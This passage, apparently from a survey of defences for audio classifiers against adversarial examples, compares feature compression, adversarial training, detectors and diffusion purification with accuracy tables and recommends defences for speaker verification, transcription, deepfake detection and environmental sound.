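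The first tests used an older statistical system that picks the speaker from a group of ten and is right 99.8% of the time on clean speech. Against attackers who ignored the defence, adding noise worked best overall. It kept accuracy at 81.2% after 100 PGD steps, but lowered accuracy on clean speech to 89.2%.

Most of the transformations, including noise, failed once the attacker took them into account. Noise had appeared to work in tests by Joshi and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to an attack that did not handle the randomness properly.

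Testing with BPDA alone would make compression at a constant bit rate look safer than it is. Formats such as MP3 can use a constant bit rate or vary it to preserve sound quality. BPDA with the identity function defeated the variable-rate versions but not the constant-rate ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the substitute gradient, because a recording compressed at a constant rate no longer lines up with the original sample by sample. FAKEBOB, which needs no substitute gradient, lowered accuracy on the constant-rate versions by 53 points for AAC and 17 for MP3 when it queried the system through the compression.

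### Feature compression

Feature compression acts after the system has turned the audio into features. Suppose a recording has N frames, each described by d numbers. The method treats each frame as a point in d-dimensional space and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the number of clusters, K = ⌈N · r⌉, where r is the compression ratio.
2. Sort the frames into K groups of similar frames with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that starts from K randomly chosen frames.
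3. Replace each group by its average and pass the K averages to the speaker model.

With r = 0.2, the best setting for the best-performing version, 500 frames become 100. Averaging partly removes a perturbation tuned to individual frames, and the random start changes the grouping on every run. The output frames may also be in a different order. A speaker model can tolerate this because it relies mainly on how the voice sounds, but a transcriber could not, since words depend on the order of sounds. A variant called warped k-means keeps the order but was no better overall against these attacks.

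An attacker might try to undo the compression by repeating every frame five times, so that each group contains copies of one frame and averages to that frame. Chen and colleagues tried this and found that the compression preserved the frames but not their order. EOT over many random groupings worked better, and its perturbations were harder to hear.

Feature compression was mediocre by itself. On the ten-speaker system, accuracy with compression was 20.8% after 100 PGD steps, even though the attack did not account for the compression. It did far better in an adversarially trained network when the attack used in training also went through the compression. The next table gives percentage accuracy for a small neural network that distinguishes 251 speakers, tested on 2,887 recordings against attackers who knew the defence.

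| Training | Clean | L∞ PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial | 95.7 | 53.8 | 85.6 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, with mean filter | 93.6 | 43.1 | 83.6 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, with rounding | 95.7 | 64.1 | 79.8 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, with noise | 95.6 | 59.2 | 94.7 | 39.8 |
| Adversarial, with feature compression | 97.8 | 85.5 | 98.1 | 39.9 |

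Mean filtering, median smoothing and downsampling all make adversarial training worse. Rounding improves robustness to PGD but reduces it against FAKEBOB. Feature compression improves every result, including clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the randomness of feature compression, which gives the network more varied training examples.

Chen and colleagues then strengthened the PGD attack on 1,000 of the recordings, averaging over 275 random groupings per step instead of 50 and taking smaller steps. This cut accuracy with feature compression from 85.5% to 60.6%. The smaller steps also lowered the accuracy of adversarial training alone, to 47.0%. The advantage of feature compression therefore shrank from 32 points to 13.6, which is still well outside the margin of error for a sample of that size.

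They also count the attacker's extra work as a benefit. The stronger attack needs 27,500 gradient computations per recording, compared with 100 when adversarial training is the only defense. This would slow an attacker who has to prepare thousands of recordings, but a single recording would take less than five minutes at 10 milliseconds per computation.

The loudness of the perturbation is a better argument for the combination. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack defeated the plain adversarially trained network every time with a perturbation 37 dB below the speech. To succeed nearly every time against the combination, the attack needed a perturbation only about 16 dB below the speech, which many listeners would notice.

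The clearest failure in the table is that adversarial training had no effect on the Kenansville attack. Adding Kenansville examples to the training data lowered clean accuracy without making the network more robust. A person would easily hear the attack, because the speech is only about 9 dB above the distortion, but no one listens to the audio sent to an automated service.

The comparison does not include a diffusion purifier, and Wu and colleagues did not test feature compression. The 60.6% on 251 speakers and the 84% on ten digits therefore don't show which defence is stronger.

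### Adding detectors to the comparison

Neither study includes a detector, although Chen and colleagues note that any effective transformation could serve as one. One reason for the omission is that detectors are evaluated by alarm rates and classifiers by accuracy. Another, which Tramèr gives, is that detection lacks the benchmarks and long-standing baselines available for robust classifiers. Without them, a new detector's results are hard to judge.

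His definitions solve the problem of units by scoring the detector and classifier as one system. Rejecting an attack counts as a success, and rejecting a clean recording counts as an error. The system is robust on a recording only if it also labels the unaltered version correctly, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

From this we can work out how good a detector would have to be to match AudioPure on the digits. If the detector screens 1,000 recordings for the undefended classifier, it can raise at most 30 false alarms and still match AudioPure's clean accuracy of 97%. That leaves 970 recordings, and PGD fools the classifier on 99% of them, or about 960. A robust accuracy of 84% allows 160 failures, of which the false alarms use up 30, so the detector can miss at most 130 attacks. It must therefore catch at least 830 of the 960, or 86.5%, even when the attacker is trying to evade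 it.

FraudWhistler, the detector that compares a speaker model's scores on eight distorted copies of a recording, can be assessed in the same way. When the task was to pick a speaker from a fixed group, it caught 86.2% of attacks and rejected 5.7% of genuine recordings, so its clean accuracy is at most 94.3%. If every attack would have succeeded without the detector, its robust accuracy is between 80.5% and 86.2%, depending on whether the false alarms and the missed attacks fall on the same recordings. These figures are for an attacker who ignores the detector. The informed attack succeeded about 75% of the time, for a robust accuracy of roughly 25%, but its perturbations were far louder than those in the tables above.

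A detector should score better than a classifier at the same budget, even when both are measured in the same units. Tramèr proved that, ignoring computing time, reaching 84% robust accuracy at 0.002 with a detector is as hard as reaching 84% at 0.001 with a classifier. He applied this conversion to 14 published detectors for images. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known, and later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

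The scoring also counts every rejected attack as a success for the defense, which is right if the attacker wants a door opened or a payment approved. If the attacker only wants to stop a voice assistant from working, a rejection achieves that. The fair measure is then the share of attacked recordings that the system labels correctly, which detection alone does not raise.

A detector has fewer errors to catch when the classifier behind it is more robust. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) argues for rejecting inputs that the classifier will probably get wrong, whether or not they are adversarial. An adversarially trained image classifier labels more than half of adversarial inputs correctly, so rejecting them all discards correct answers. The adversarially trained digit classifier is still right on 71% of attacked recordings. A detector that caught half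 of the remaining 29% would raise the robust accuracy to about 85%, before subtracting false alarms. An informed attacker would again target both the detector and the classifier, so this figure is a goal to test against rather than a prediction.

### The families side by side

In the next table, the figures for robust accuracy on digits come from the AudioPure tests, and the other entries come from separate studies. The table lists filters and diffusion models separately because, although both act on the input, they differ in almost every other way.

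| | Detection | Adversarial training | Filters | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the attacker | Cannot fool the model and the detector with one quiet perturbation | Stays within the norm and budget used in training | Does not know the filter | Uses perturbations that the added noise can mask |
| Effect on clean recordings | Rejects 1% to 7% in the speaker tests | No loss on digits, 2 to 3 points on 251 speakers, more on harder tasks | 0 to 1 point on digits | 3 points on digits, severe damage to sentences when the model does not suit them |
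| Robustness to an informed attacker | From almost none to a perturbation 30 times as large, depending on the alteration | 71% on digits, 47% on 251 speakers | 1% on digits | At most 84% on digits |
| Training cost | Low; many need only clean recordings to set a threshold | About six times ordinary training, repeated for every model | None | One diffusion model for each kind of audio, often available pretrained |
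| Running cost | From almost nothing to eight extra runs of the model | None | Almost none | 0.05 to 1 second per second of audio on a graphics card |
| Change to the protected model | None | New weights | None | None |

An operator who cannot change the model can use only detection or purification. If the limit is instead on computation per recording, the remaining options are adversarial training and the lightweight detectors that use the model's own scores.

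### How the task changes the choice

For a device that recognises a few command words, adversarial training is the better choice. It adds no computation at run time, and it did not reduce clean accuracy in the digit test. AudioPure may be more robust, but its lead is uncertain and it needs more power than a small battery can supply. AudioPure makes more sense on a server whose operator has to use a fixed classifier. Detectors that compare labels are weak here because, with only ten possible labels, the two being compared can easily match.

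Most attackers of such a device have to play sound into its microphone, so liveness detection is another possible defence, one that Chen and colleagues call promising. It looks for differences between a live human voice and sound from a loudspeaker. It doesn't protect against a perturbed file sent directly to a server.

For transcription, detection is the best choice if the attacker wants a particular sentence. WaveGuard's mel inversion needs no training and forced such an attacker to use a perturbation about 30 times as large. It is much less useful against an attacker who changes one word or garbles the transcript. For those attacks, the best evidence is for a denoiser trained together with a frozen recogniser. Diffusion purification is worth considering only if its model has been trained on full sentences.

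In speaker verification, the system can usually fall back on a password, so a false alarm delays a legitimate customer but doesn't deny them access. Detection is therefore more attractive here than elsewhere. A purifier can also raise the alarm, in addition to producing a cleaner score. Bai and colleagues caution that a detector's best threshold may change with the model and the recordings, so a bank would have to set it again after each update.

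Adversarial training with feature compression is a candidate if the bank can retrain its model. Chen and colleagues expect their results to carry over to verification, but they tested only whether a model could identify which known speaker was talking. All 251 speakers in their main test were in the training data, while a verifier has to handle voices that were not. Joshi and colleagues' noise defence worked on 40 known speakers but failed in verification, so adversarial training with feature compression needs its own verification test.

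The difficulty of an attack also depends on how the audio reaches the classifier. Lan and colleagues rank attacks over the telephone network as harder than attacks through the air, because calls add jitter and compression to the losses in the room. They rank both as harder than sending a file. A bank that accepts voices only by phone is therefore harder to attack than one whose app uploads recordings.

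Deepfake detection is the hardest case, since every defence interferes with the faint evidence that detection depends on. Adversarial training nearly quadrupled the EER on clean audio. Kayhan and Yan add that retraining ties a defence to the attacks used in training and is impractical for fixed detectors when attack settings keep changing. Their gated purifier leaves most clean recordings unaltered, but it is slow and made many errors under an informed attack, so it suits an investigator who can wait and check the result by other means. For screening live calls, a simple alteration such as rounding is fast enough, but it would need a stronger adaptive test before anyone relied on it.

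For environmental sound, the evidence is too limited for a firm recommendation. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues found that adversarial training consistently reduced clean accuracy, but they perturbed spectrograms instead of audio. Purification is difficult because rain, engines and drills resemble the noise that a purifier removes. A diffusion model trained on speech would probably damage these sounds or make them more like a voice. A developer would need to train one on a wide range of sounds, then check the accuracy for each class, since an average could hide losses in the noisiest classes. Until someone has done that, adversarial training on the waveform is the safer starting point, with a perturbation budget small enough that the classifier still recognises a siren.
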